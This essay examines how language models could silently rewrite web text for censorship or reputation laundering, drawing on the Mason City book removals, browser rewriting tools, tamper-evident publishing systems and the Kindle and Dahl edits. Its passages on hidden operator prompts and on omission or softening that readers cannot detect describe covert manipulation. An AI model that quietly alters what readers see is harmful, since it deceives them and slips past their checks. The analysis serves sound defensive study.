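# Rewriting web content with generative AI for censorship and reputation laundering

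## How web text can be rewritten before it is read

Rewriting web content with generative AI means using a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate new text from a prompt, to change a document's wording before a reader sees it. Translators, summarisers and reading aids for blind users do this every day. A government can use the same technique for censorship by removing an unwelcome fact from a page that people can still open. A company can use it for reputation laundering, which means improving the public record of a person, firm or product by changing what people read about it without any change in its conduct.

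Such changes to what a text says are content manipulation. The term covers accidents as well as deliberate edits, because both misinform the reader equally. Visibility control determines whether people can find or open a document, without changing its words. *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (2024), a paper on detecting blocked pages, lists its common technical forms: false answers from the system that translates web names into addresses, filters that drop network traffic, notices shown in place of the requested page, and removal of the information. Pushing a page far down the search results has a similar effect. The paper also mentions spreading false competing stories, which adds new documents without changing the original's wording or access to it.

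Visibility control applies to a whole document, while content manipulation changes the text within it. A website that deletes an article exercises visibility control, but if it deletes only one paragraph, it manipulates content, and most visitors will take the shortened article for the whole.

### Removal without rewriting in Mason City, Iowa

A language model can be used for censorship without changing any text. In May 2023 Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, signed Senate File 496, which requires school library books to be "age appropriate" and excludes any that describe or depict a sex act. The Mason City school district had only the summer to comply. *19 books pulled from Mason City school libraries* (Schmidt, 2023) reported that staff compiled a master list of commonly challenged books, kept those that had drawn complaints about sexual content, and ran them through "AI software". Bridgette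 Exman, the assistant superintendent, told Popular Science in *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* that the software was ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Staff asked it whether each book contained a description or depiction of a sex act, and *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reported that they checked almost 50 titles. ChatGPT answered yes for 19, including *Beloved*, *The Handmaid's Tale* and *Friday Night Lights*, and the district removed them from its libraries for grades 7 to 12.

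The screening was crude. When Popular Science asked ChatGPT whether the 19 titles contained "explicit or sexual scenes", it identified only four that did. The looser wording of the question may explain much of that gap, but two further queries about *The Kite Runner* produced contradictory answers. Exman did compare the district's answers with her own reading and show the final list to a teacher librarian, and the superintendent, Pat Hamilton, looked up the titles on BookLooks.org, where parents review books. Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association told Pendharkar that the district should have followed its own review policy and consulted librarians and educators. In *AI Harm Report*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Schroeder and Winters treated the episode as generative AI's entry into censorship. Exman's defence was that other Iowa schools were removing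 far more than 19 books, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *Why This School District Used A.I. to Help Determine Which Books to Ban*. In April 2026 a federal appeals court allowed the law to be enforced again, as Iowa Public Radio reported in *Appeals court permits enforcement of 2023 law on school programs, books*.

Nobody changed the text of the books. The district stored them at its Administrative Center while it waited for guidance from the state, and a newspaper printed the titles, so parents knew which books had been removed. A pupil who bought *Beloved* in a shop or borrowed it in another town could still read what Toni Morrison wrote, because the district did not control those copies.

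If the district had instead lent e-books through software that used a model to remove the offending scenes as each page opened, the catalogue would have looked complete. No list of 19 titles would have reached the newspaper, and pupils would have had little reason to look for another copy.

### Who can change a text between author and reader

A web text passes through several hands, and a model can now sit at each of them.

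Web text can first be altered while its author is writing it. Many people write with an AI assistant, which could tone down an accusation before any finished version exists. An analysis by the Pew Research Center, which Sky TG24 covered in *L'Ai (ri)scrive i contenuti del web* (2026), found that almost 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's arrival show significant traces of AI writing or revision. The figure does not measure how often the tools changed an author's meaning.

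The host, whoever runs the website or the server behind it, holds the file and can edit it for everyone at once or send different words to different visitors. Older personalisation software could only swap blocks of text that a person had written beforehand. Sphere Partners, a technology vendor, advertises a site where a visitor states a role and a purpose, and a model writes a briefing for that visitor in under two seconds and for less than ten cents. These are the vendor's own figures, but they give an idea of what a publisher would now pay.

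Web text passes through intermediaries between host and reader, and some can rewrite it more easily than others. Network carriers usually can't, because most web traffic is encrypted. They can cut a connection but cannot read or edit the text it carries, which is one reason censors who work at the network level block pages instead of rewriting them. Search engines, translation services and chatbots can rewrite text far more easily because they read the page and pass on their own version. The company that operates such a service can give its model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally do not see. Content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages on servers close to readers, can also alter pages when a site entrusts them with its unencrypted text.

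On the reader's device, the browser, its extensions, the operating system and any pre-installed app may handle the text before it appears on the screen. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025), a paper on where states and companies exert control over the internet, considers apps, web servers and AI models together. It suggests hosting content on a decentralised network to counter control through servers, and running a model locally and reconstructing the prompts to counter control through models, but marks both remedies as hard. A local model removes the remote operator but retains whatever its developer trained into it.

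Finally, readers may ask a model for a summary, a translation or a simpler version of a text. They know that they are not reading the author's words, but they know much less about what else shaped the result, because it also depends on the operator's instructions and the model's training.

### Four kinds of edit

The same few kinds of edit are possible at any of these points. An invented sentence about an invented novel can illustrate them: "The ministry banned *The Orchard Ledger* in 2019 because the novel describes police shooting at striking miners."

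| Edit | What the editor does | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves something out | The ministry banned *The Orchard Ledger* in 2019. |
| Substitution | Puts a different claim in place of the original one | The ministry banned *The Orchard Ledger* in 2019 because the novel copies passages from an older book. |
| Softening | Keeps the claim but weakens or blurs it | The ministry restricted *The Orchard Ledger* in 2019 because the novel describes unrest at a mine. |
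| Insertion | Adds a claim that the author did not make | The ministry banned *The Orchard Ledger*, which historians dismiss as fantasy, in 2019 because the novel describes police shooting at striking miners. |

Substitution and insertion add new claims, which a sceptical reader can check without seeing the author's version. For example, the reader can look up whether the novelist copied from an older book, or which historians dismissed it. To detect omission or softening, a reader needs the original sentence. After an omission, every word in the shortened sentence is true, so a fact-checker would pass it. Softening is nearly as hard to catch, because "unrest at a mine" is a defensible description of a shooting at a mine.

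A silent omission is one that the reader isn't told about. An ellipsis, or a line saying that the text is an extract, is enough to make the omission open. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so a fact missing from a single summary proves very little about anyone's intentions. An omission becomes suspicious when the same kind of fact is missing from many texts while comparable facts remain, or when someone finds the instruction that caused it.

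### Three arrangements of text and reader

Whether a reader can get hold of the original sentence depends on how the text reaches the screen.

On the traditional web, people directly read stored originals, which are fixed texts that anyone can compare with other versions. The server sends a file and the browser displays it, so two people who open a page at the same moment normally see the same words. The host can still edit the file, but the new version will then differ from any earlier copy saved on somebody's disk or in an archive.

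A reader may also see a stored original through a rewriting layer, which is software that uses a language model to change the text before it reaches the screen. Examples include a chatbot that summarises a news article and a browser that simplifies the article in place. The original is still on the publisher's server, so a reader who suspects a change can open it directly if the address still works.

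Generated-only content has no stored original. A model writes the text on request and may word it differently the next time. It can produce a whole web page this way. *Generative UI* (2026), a study of web pages made by language models, compared a model's pages with single-page sites that people had built to a written brief. The sources behind a model's page may well exist elsewhere on the web, but the page itself has no earlier version. If it mentions *The Orchard Ledger* and not the miners, a critic can call the account incomplete but cannot point to a sentence that somebody removed.

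### The Small World Web

*The small world web of AI* (Zilberman and Jackson, 2025), a University of Oxford paper for the networking workshop HotNets, describes a prototype that would turn ordinary web pages into generated-only content, for reasons unrelated to censorship. Zilberman and Jackson observe that a lot of web content is generic. If a model on the reader's device can produce boilerplate text and stock pictures from a short prompt, servers need to store and send only the prompt. Earlier, in *Exploring the Potential of Generative AI for the World Wide Web*, AlDahoul, Hong and colleagues (2023) used WebDiffusion to generate the images on web pages from prompts. They found that only powerful graphics processors could compete with downloading the pictures.

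The prototype uses HTTP/2, a widely used version of the protocol by which browsers and servers exchange pages, and works as follows.

1. When browser and server connect, HTTP/2 already has them exchange a list of settings. Zilberman and Jackson add one entry, with the value 1 for a program that can work with generated content. If both sides send it, they proceed. Software that does not recognise the entry ignores it, so older browsers carry on as usual.
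2. The browser asks for a page. The server sends a skeleton of the page in which certain blocks hold a label, "img" or "txt", and a prompt in place of the picture or the paragraph. For text the prompt can consist of bullet points.
3. The browser picks out these blocks and hands each prompt to a model on the device, which writes the text or draws the picture.
4. The browser puts the results where the blocks stood, fetches any ordinary files that the page still needs, and shows the finished page.

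Even a reader whose browser cannot generate content may receive generated text, because the server can run the prompt itself and send the result. The server then doesn't have to store the original file as well as the prompt. Zilberman and Jackson propose a similar compromise for content delivery networks, whose servers would store only prompts and generate the content on request.

In the text trial, a newspaper article shrank from 2,400 bytes to 778. Regenerating the article took 41.9 seconds on a laptop and more than ten seconds on a workstation, and the first attempts were considerably off the proper length. Zilberman and Jackson also tested four small models on expanding bullet points into paragraphs. Average similarity scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, and the paragraphs missed the requested word count by up to 20%.

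These scores come from Sentence-BERT, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A score close to 1 indicates a close match. The method compared the model's paragraph with the bullet points it was written from, not with the original human text, so the scores don't reflect anything lost when the bullet points were drawn up. If the bullets for the invented sentence read "novel, banned by ministry, 2019", a paragraph without the miners could still score very well. A high average also doesn't rule out a change to a single important word in a long paragraph.

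The time and energy required make early adoption for text unlikely. Zilberman and Jackson call their own results "not encouraging", because generating text on the device takes too long and saves no energy. Their laptop needed 32 seconds and about 0.01 watt-hours to generate a block of 250 words. Sending the same 1,250 bytes normally would take roughly one two-hundredth of that energy, at the 0.038 watt-hours per megabyte they cite for the network. The block of text also shrank by a factor of less than two, compared with about 306 for a large picture, because text takes up little of a web page to begin with. Zilberman and Jackson expect faster models and better chips to change the balance, and their timings come from small 2025 models on a laptop with an M1 Pro processor. Even so, anyone who adopts the scheme to save space has good reason to start with pictures and leave the text unchanged.

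A more basic objection to treating this design as a danger to contested documents is that it is not meant for them. In Zilberman and Jackson's example of a travel blog, general remarks about travelling and stock landscapes become prompts, while photographs from the actual hike remain stored files. A banned novel or an angry review would seem to belong with the stored files.

Somebody, however, has to decide what counts as unique. Zilberman and Jackson suggest a one-bit tag in website management software that marks each item as "generatable" or "unique", with defaults that can differ between page templates. For existing pages, they propose a script that finds suitable content and replaces it with prompts, perhaps with a human editor checking the conversion in the early years. They concede that recognising content that AI should not generate is a challenge. Their own examples do not separate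 the two categories very clearly. The text about the hiking route may stay as it is, or it may become bullet points from which a model can restore it "without loss of information". They name news items as typical unique content, but the text they chose to compress was a newspaper article.

So the objection holds for the design's purpose but much less for its mechanism, which will convert anything that carries the tag. A dishonest host can already falsify an article by editing the file, but once prompts have replaced the article, the server no longer holds a fixed text that a critic could ask to see. The model's supplier also gains some influence over the wording. Zilberman and Jackson expect model updates to arrive with browser updates, so a page's wording could change from one week to the next without any action by its author or host.

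### WebPerceptor and the publisher's variants

WebPerceptor is an open-source plug-in that changes a web page in the reader's browser and leaves the stored original unchanged (O'Hagan, Wilson and McGill, 2026). It works with Chromium, the software on which Google Chrome and several other browsers run. When a page loads, the plug-in finds the text and can hide it before it appears. It sends the text in batches, along with a prompt, to a language model on the same computer or in the cloud. It can then replace the original text with the model's answer, add the answer after it, or leave a gap in its place. The layout, logo and web address stay the same, so the result looks to the reader like the page the publisher put out.

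With a suitable prompt, such a tool could make all four edits to the sentence about *The Orchard Ledger*, on any site and without the site's cooperation. Who writes the prompt therefore matters a great deal. In *Evaluating Personalised Generative User Interfaces on an AI Mediated Web*, O'Hagan (2026) distinguishes tools whose users choose the prompts and the passages to change from tools whose provider chooses both and may or may not tell the users. The same code that simplifies English for a person who asks for it could be used for censorship if a browser's maker fixed the prompt and concealed it.

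O'Hagan compares this with rewriting by the publisher. When an article is published, a model on the publisher's server could produce and store several variants, each for a different group of readers. O'Hagan's example is a news story in moderate and extreme versions for the left and for the right. The site chooses which version to show based on what visitors have declared about themselves or what tracking has revealed. The publisher controls these variants, whereas whoever sets the prompt controls a plug-in's rewriting, and the publisher may never learn that readers saw different words.

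The two methods also differ in how readers can detect them. Someone who distrusts a plug-in can open the page in another browser to see the publisher's text. That test can fail when the publisher serves variants, because the altered text comes from the server and another browser may well receive the same variant. Two readers with different profiles would have to compare their versions, and even then they would learn only that the versions differ, unless the publisher had released an authoritative one.

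Several other tools work on the same principle as WebPerceptor. Spegel, a hobby project that its maker presented in *introducing spegel* (2025), fetches a page, passes it through a model with the user's prompt and shows the result in a text window. Gem Browser, an experiment by the Google DeepMind engineer Vidy Thatte, mostly changes how pages look. Dellinger (2026), in *This AI Browser Is Building the Front End for the Dead Internet*, describes websites that turn into punk zines or comic books. Vargas (2026), in *Gem Browser imagines an internet where every website is yours to redesign*, asks what happens to the publisher's own presentation when this happens.

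*LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025) describes a browser extension that reorganises live pages for blind users. Because a model can lose a product link or add stray text, the extension has a safeguard: it shows the new version only if it is more than 90% similar to the source. This check should stop a badly mangled page, but it offers less protection against a careful editor, who needs to change only one clause to change the meaning.

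These tools show that a page can be rewritten as it is displayed, but they are not evidence that a censor or a company has done it. The Small World Web ran in a stand-alone program that its makers wrote for it, and no ordinary browser supports it. Website Modifier, a public browser extension that fills any page with AI-generated text and pictures, had about ten users in July 2026, according to ExtScope's *Website Modifier* page. Its Chrome Web Store listing recommends it for parody and for teaching students how easily someone can alter digital content.

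The researchers themselves raise the question of trust. O'Hagan and colleagues write that the idea of a "shared, canonical, objective web" will no longer hold once AI mediates what people see when they browse, and they discuss benefits as well as harms. In *interception*, an essay about the same technique on the aifocus blog, a developer is enthusiastic about letting people adapt the web to their needs but warns of malicious interceptors that make a page misleading or harmful. Zilberman and Jackson worry most about personalisation. A model on the device could use information about a reader's background and hobbies to write whatever keeps that reader engaged, and they want the community to address the risk of echo chambers and malicious use before anyone deploys the system. They point out that a server can personalise text too, so the problem does not depend on their protocol. They also note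 that generated text may drift from the original meaning, and that somebody has to find a way to verify text that was generated only on the reader's own device.

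## The theory of why altering text differs from blocking documents

Before language models could rewrite a page, computer scientists worked on a simpler threat, a censor who makes a document disappear. They proposed making more copies than the censor could reach. Anderson's *The Eternity Service* proposed the best-known version in 1996, using the printing press as its model. By the time the authorities executed William Tyndale, printers had produced some 50,000 copies of his English New Testament, far too many for the bishops to collect and burn.

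Anderson feared that electronic publishing would undo this protection. A document on the web was stored on a few servers, and a court or a government could force the servers' owners to remove it. In 1995, during a dispute over leaked internal documents, the Church of Scientology had obtained court orders and raided a site in the United States, then an internet provider in Amsterdam.

In Anderson's scheme, a user pays a fee, perhaps $99.95 to store a one-megabyte file for 50 years. In the simplest design, 100 servers around the world each keep a copy. The user remembers ten of them, chosen at random, to check that they still have the file, and destroys the record of the other 90. A judge can make the user name the ten servers and make those servers erase the file, but 90 copies survive in places that nobody can list. Even the person who posted the file can't delete it from the system, so threatening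 that person won't get it removed.

Anderson's main concern was availability, which in computer security means that people can still access the data. But he also wanted to stop the powerful from "rewriting history", and a dishonest server administrator may alter a file instead of erasing it. He wrote that a system with seven copies and a suitable protocol for comparing them can withstand any two dishonest administrators. But if six copies vanish, the last one may be a forgery. Digital signatures are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the system signs every file, readers can tell whether a copy is genuine, so one surviving true copy is enough.

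### How Publius and Freenet check a copy

Two systems from 2000 implemented these ideas in working software. *Publius* (Waldman, Rubin and Cranor, 2000) runs on ordinary web servers. It ties a document to its web address with a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from the file and changes if any character in the file changes.

1. The publisher's software encrypts the document with a random key. It splits the key into *n* shares, so that any *k* of them can rebuild the key while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.
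2. For each share, the software joins the document and the share together and computes a hash of the result. This hash determines which server will receive that share, along with a full encrypted copy of the document.
3. The software strings the hashes together to form the document's address.
4. A reader's software fetches one encrypted copy and *k* shares, rebuilds the key, decrypts the document and computes the hashes again. If they match the ones in the address, the document is intact. If they don't, the software tries other shares and other copies.

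Older browsers accepted addresses of at most 256 characters, which limited a document to 20 servers. To suppress the document, a censor must destroy all the encrypted copies or *n* − *k* + 1 of the key shares, where *n* is the number of servers and *k* is the number of shares needed to rebuild the key. With 20 servers and a key that needs three shares, the censor must destroy 18 shares.

Publius's update feature left it vulnerable to altered text. When publishers updated their own documents, the servers sent readers to a new address. Dishonest administrators could plant a false forwarding address, and if *k* servers returned the same one, the reader would receive a different document. A larger *k* made this substitution harder but deletion easier, because the censor needed to destroy fewer shares. Waldman and colleagues let publishers mark a document as impossible to update, which made the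 reader's software ignore all forwarding addresses.

*Freenet*, a paper by Clarke, Sandberg and colleagues from the same period, describes the Freenet network, which stores files on its users' computers. A request passes from one computer to the next until it reaches one that has the file. Each computer that passes the file back keeps a copy, so popular files multiply. Files that nobody requests eventually disappear. In a simulation with 1,000 computers, the median request still took fewer than 20 steps after 30% of the machines had failed.

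A Freenet address can be the hash of the file itself, or it can depend on the author's signature. In both cases the reader's software detects a forgery. Freenet also offers addresses made from a short description, such as the title of a book. These are easier to remember but weaker, because anyone who guesses the description can sign a different file under the same name. Even then, the attack may fail and create more copies of the genuine file, because a computer that already has that file sends it back along the path the forgery took.

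All these checks compare exact characters. A hash can show that a text has changed, but not how much or whether the change matters. Correcting a comma and removing the striking miners from the sentence about *The Orchard Ledger* both produce a mismatch, as would an honest translation. The checks work well for a reader who wants the author's own words and has the right address, but they cannot distinguish a fair summary from a censored one.

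### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose a censor has a 0.7 probability of corrupting any given copy of a document. If there are 20 copies and the attempts are independent, the probability of corrupting all of them is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, so the censor will almost always miss at least one.

That figure assumes that readers can recognise an intact copy. Without a hash or a signature, they might trust the majority version. If all the corrupted copies agree, the probability that intact copies form a majority of the 20 is only about 0.017. Readers' chance of identifying the true text therefore depends mostly on having a way to verify a single copy.

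Suppose readers get their information from three language models instead of 20 copies, and the censor has a 0.7 chance of influencing each model. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three give the altered account is 0.7³, or 0.343. If one legal order binds all three providers, the probability is 0.7, the same as for a single model.

Reality may well lie between these two cases. For example, there might be a 0.4 chance of an order that binds everyone and, without such an order, a 0.5 chance that the censor corrupts each source independently. The risk for any single source is still 0.7 (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). With three sources, the chance that the censor corrupts them all is 0.475 (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5³). With 20 sources, it falls to about 0.4, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.4.

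| Number of sources | Independent attempts | 0.4 chance of a shared order | One order always binds all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 0.475 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

*Probability that the censor corrupts every source. The inputs are illustrative.*

The figures for three models also make the reader's position look better than it is, because they apply only to someone who asks all three. A reader who asks one model faces a risk of 0.7, whatever the others would have answered. If a reader asks all three and only one answer mentions the miners, no signature shows which answer is right. The differing answer does at least give the reader a reason to look for other evidence of the shooting.

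Independence means that the censor's success with one source doesn't change the chance of success with another. Even stored copies may not be independent. Anderson worried that a rich opponent might quietly buy enough servers to hold every copy of a file. Copying also doesn't protect a text that somebody altered before the first copy was made, since all 20 copies will contain the alteration.

Models have more in common than servers in different countries do. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe "downstream providers", companies that buy access to another firm's model and offer it to their own customers, so several competing apps may depend on one model. Models can also learn from the same censored texts. *Censorship Chokepoints* cites work by Yang and Roberts on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopaedia that stands in for the blocked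 Chinese Wikipedia. Word representations trained on Baidu Baike linked democracy and freedom with positive ideas less strongly than those trained on Wikipedia did.

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) found signs of censorship bias in every popular model tested. This makes it hard to believe that models are fully independent, but it doesn't give a number for the middle column of the table, because models can share a tendency without leaving out the same facts.

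### What survives in each arrangement

Where people read stored originals directly, the older defences apply almost unchanged. Someone can copy the page, publish its hash and show later that the host altered it.

With a rewriting layer, the original also survives and its hash still matches, but the reader sees the altered text, and intact copies do not help unless the reader opens one. Sadeddine and colleagues imagine a future in which people send every question to a model and no longer visit the pages behind its answers. Publishers would then lose advertising income and donations, and some might stop writing. If they did, there would be fewer originals to compare with, although Sadeddine and colleagues present this as an extrapolation, not as something they measured.

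Content that exists only as generated answers has no fixed original to hash. Two unaltered answers to the same question will usually be worded differently, so a difference between them does not indicate tampering. Readers can still check the facts in an answer, but this will not reveal the omitted miners unless readers already suspect that the miners exist.

### Blocking and rewriting compared

Blocking is easy to carry out because one rule can cut off a whole site for a whole country, and it works the same way every time. Its main drawback is that the rule also blocks material the censor wasn't targeting. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego who studies Chinese censorship, told Chen (2020), in *Molly Roberts on Censored*, that countries with trade, travel and research ties find it very hard to keep foreign information out entirely, and that trying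 has an economic cost.

Rewriting requires a model to process each page, and the model may miss a passage or damage a harmless one. If a service already uses a model to summarise or translate pages, adding an instruction to rewrite them takes very little extra computation. The model can remove one sentence and leave the rest of a useful page in place, so a censor no longer has to choose between blocking a whole scientific site and tolerating one article on it.

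Blocking is also usually easier to notice than rewriting. A blocked page tends to show at least an error message, and the reader can then look for another copy, whereas a rewritten page loads normally. Some services could announce their cuts, but few seem to. *Lost in Translation*, a study of five online translation services, found that four censored silently.

If somebody spots an edit, the operator can blame the model, since models make mistakes. This excuse works very well for one incident but becomes less plausible with repetition. Suppose a summariser that nobody has tampered with leaves out the striking miners 30% of the time. Ten summaries in a row without them would occur by chance about six times in a million. Such a run shows that the omissions have a systematic cause, but not that anyone intended them, because a model with a gap in its training data could make the same omission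 every time.

Tailoring text to each reader makes the pattern of censorship harder to find. A blocking rule can distinguish between countries or accounts, but it can only show or withhold a document. A model can soften a passage for one reader, drop it for another, and leave it untouched for a journalist who is likely to check. However, tailoring makes the censor's work more complex, and each additional version is another piece of evidence that could leak.

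### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts's 2018 book *Censored* explains why incomplete censorship can work. She distinguishes three methods.

Fear deters people from writing or reading something because they know they may be punished. It works only if they know what is off limits, so the censor has to reveal which subjects are forbidden. Threats can also make people angry, and a frightened public stops telling the government about local problems. Roberts found that the Chinese government therefore aims fear mainly at journalists and prominent social media users.

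Friction makes information harder to reach without forbidding access, for example by making a page load slowly or moving a search result far down the list. Roberts calls this a "tax on information". Most people are busy and not very interested in politics, so a little extra effort is enough to turn many of them away. They may not realise that anyone has interfered, because a slow connection could also be a technical fault.

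Flooding means publishing large amounts of other material to distract from an event. Roberts explained in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, that flooding and friction both depend on impatience, because people read what is slightly easier to get.

Silent rewriting has most in common with friction, though it does not fit neatly under any of these headings. A rewritten page arrives quickly and appears to answer the reader's question, but anyone who wants to verify it must find the original and compare the two. If Roberts is right that small inconveniences deter most people from looking for banned information, they should deter even more people from checking a text that seems complete. Rewriting can also serve flooding, since a model can produce large numbers of competing accounts, but in that case the original remains unaltered among them.

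Roberts points out that friction works less well in a crisis, when people search harder because their own safety may depend on what they find. She noted that more people in China got around the censorship during the early months of COVID-19. Altered text may share this weakness, since a worried reader who checks several sources could discover a rewritten passage. But friction leaves such readers unsatisfied, so they keep searching, while a plausible altered answer may end the search.

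### When censorship backfires

Visible censorship can attract attention to what it is meant to hide, which is known as the Streisand effect. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) describes the case behind the name. In February 2003, the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million because his online archive of the Californian coast included a picture of her house. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, the total passed 420,000.

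The essay *Exploring the Streisand Effect* gives several reasons why censorship can backfire. Censorship is interesting in itself, it suggests that the hidden information is worth having, and it offends people. None of these reasons applies unless somebody knows that censorship has taken place. Jansen and Martin list concealment first among the tactics that censors use to limit outrage, and describe it as censorship of censorship. In 2009 the trading company Trafigura obtained an injunction that stopped *The Guardian* from reporting a parliamentary question about toxic waste, and even from revealing that the injunction existed. The newspaper printed a statement that it could not report a question in Parliament, and Twitter users worked out the rest overnight. They knew what to look for because the newspaper's report had a gap, which a smoothly rewritten report would not have had.

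Blocking can also backfire without any outrage. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) studies China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014. Millions of people acquired virtual private networks, which route a connection through a computer abroad, to get back to their photographs. The same software let them reach other blocked sites. People with no previous interest in politics joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and began to follow Chinese activists.

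Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the Streisand effect because fewer people overall saw the newly blocked material, while more people saw material that the government had banned long before. Rewriting avoids triggering either effect. If Instagram had stayed online with a few captions altered, its users would have had nothing to protest and no need for new software.

East German television helps test how long altered content can avoid a backlash, because the state broadcaster distorted the news rather than merely withholding a channel. *Sometimes Less Is More* (Gläßel and Paula, 2019) combined 17,551 approval ratings from weekly surveys in 1989 with daily records of what West German news programmes had covered. Only some parts of the country could receive West German television, and viewers there, who could compare the two, strongly disapproved of the state news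 when it censored blatantly. This suggests that altered content can provoke the same backlash as a ban once people can check it against an independent account. However, those viewers could make the comparison just by changing the channel, and each broadcast was the same for everyone who watched it.

### Censorship at chokepoints

Older classifications sort censorship by where it happens: on the reader's device, in the network or on the server. In *Censorship Chokepoints*, Zhang and Sastry argue that this no longer describes what censors do. The Chinese video app YY, for instance, checks chat messages against blacklists on the user's phone. When it finds a listed word, it sends the message and the identities of both users to a remote server. Zhang and Sastry propose looking instead for chokepoints, the places where a great deal of information passes as content is made and delivered.

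They call a chokepoint hard if the censorship is explicit and permanently removes information, as when a platform deletes an activist's account. At a soft chokepoint, the interference is less noticeable and no information is permanently lost. Their examples include throttled connections, silently reordered search results and AI models whose answers follow a government's interests. They judge that soft chokepoints take fewer resources to exploit, are harder to detect and are used more often.

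These ratings are judgements from a survey of the literature, not measurements. One of the studies cited for them illustrates how smooth service can hide filtering. Of 3,160 search results tested from China, 400 of Google's links were inaccessible, compared with 171 of Baidu's. Baidu filtered more finely, so its users saw fewer broken links that might have made them suspect filtering.

The distinction between hard and soft chokepoints combines two things that rewriting can separate: whether readers notice and whether anyone can recover the information. A deliberately bad AI summary of a news article is soft in both respects, because it escapes notice and the article still exists. If a host silently edits the only copy, the change also escapes notice, but the loss is permanent. When the content exists only as generated text, there may be no loss in this sense, because the missing sentence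 was never written.

### Reasons for doubt

The theory so far makes silent rewriting look very attractive to a censor. Several facts make it less so.

Most originals remain online, and one person who compares them with the altered version can tell everyone else. Suppose each reader independently has a one in a thousand chance of checking. The chance that nobody checks is about 0.00005 if 10,000 people read the same altered page, but about 0.82 if only 200 people read it. So a low rate of checking may be enough to protect famous texts, while a local report or a review of an obscure product could stay altered for years. Showing different versions to different readers also weakens this protection, because the person who checks may not have received the edit.

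Companies that sell models also compete, and they would lose customers if they became known for doctoring answers. But competition discourages only the doctoring that customers notice, and it helps little where the same law binds every company in the market. A foreign service may then be the best source of an independent answer, if people can reach it.

Anyone with the skill and a suitable computer can also avoid the remote operator by running an open model, whose files are free to download. Zhang and Sastry rate this remedy as only moderately effective. They note that careful wording may get around refusals the developer trained into the model, and that volunteers distribute versions without such restrictions. People who already suspect a problem are the most likely to go to this trouble.

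Silent rewriting predates AI. Mizhang Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr (2023) write in *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* that publishers in China often cut or alter translated books, mostly without telling readers or authors. A model can rewrite text faster and give each reader a different version. A human editor produces one edition for all buyers, so any missing paragraphs a critic finds are missing from every copy.

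Gläßel and Paula warn that false accusations of censorship can turn the public against honest news organisations, which leave out stories they cannot confirm. Treating every incomplete summary as deliberate manipulation would do similar damage and make it easier for a real censor to dismiss a well-founded complaint.

We can't tell from this reasoning how often people rewrite text to mislead. The 0.7 in the calculations and the one reader in a thousand are both assumptions. Even Roberts, with years of data on Chinese censorship, told Chen that she could measure its effect on access to information but could say little about its effect on opinion or action. Counting cases will not settle the frequency either, because it misses edits that nobody noticed. Jansen and Martin point out a similar bias in stories about the Streisand effect, arguing that people remember the failures of censorship because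 they are surprising, while in everyday life the powerful side usually wins.

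## Recorded cases of altered books, films and chatbot answers

A connection to readers' devices, or control of the database they relied on, was enough to change a text they already had, even without a language model.

### Orwell on the Kindle, 2009

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from the Kindles of customers who had bought them, and refunded the money. Drew Herdener, an Amazon spokesman, said that a third party without the rights had put the books on sale through Amazon's self-service platform, and that the company removed them after the rights holder complained (Italie, 2009, *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle*). Customer service's email to buyers did not mention piracy and implied that the publisher, MobileReference, had chosen to withdraw the books. Herdener said the email was wrong.

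Customers noticed because Amazon told them about the removal and the refund. The deletion affected fewer than 2,000 Kindles, according to the settlement documents described in *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009). One of them belonged to Justin Gawronski, a Michigan high school student who had made "copious notes" on *1984* for a summer assignment. Gawronski and another customer sued, saying the notes were useless without the book.

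Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless and painfully out of line with our principles", according to eWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Suit, but Will Other Issues Follow?* The company offered to restore the novels or pay $30, according to *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009). It also paid $150,000 to settle the suit, most of it for charity. Amazon promised not to "remotely delete or modify" works on Kindles, except in cases such as court orders and computer viruses, according to FindLaw, a legal information site.

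This was visibility control, since Amazon removed whole books rather than altering their text. Amazon could just as easily have used the same wireless link to deliver a different version of *1984*, and the settlement covered that possibility by including the word "modify".

### Roald Dahl's revised e-books, 2023

In February 2023, people who had bought e-books of Roald Dahl's children's novels found that the wording had changed. The Times of London, in a story excerpted by Slashdot's *Roald Dahl eBooks Reportedly Censored Remotely*, reported hundreds of changes to language about weight, mental health, violence, gender and race. For example, Augustus Gloop was no longer described as fat, nor Mrs Twit as fearfully ugly.

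Some edits to Roald Dahl's books replaced whole passages, according to *Roald Dahl revision controversy*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. In *James and the Giant Peach*, the centipede used to sing that Aunt Sponge was "tremendously flabby" and Aunt Spiker was "thin as a wire". In the new lyrics, both aunts are simply nasty and frightful. Willy Wonka originally described testing Hair Toffee on an Oompa-Loompa, who grew a huge black beard, but in the revised text he tries it himself.

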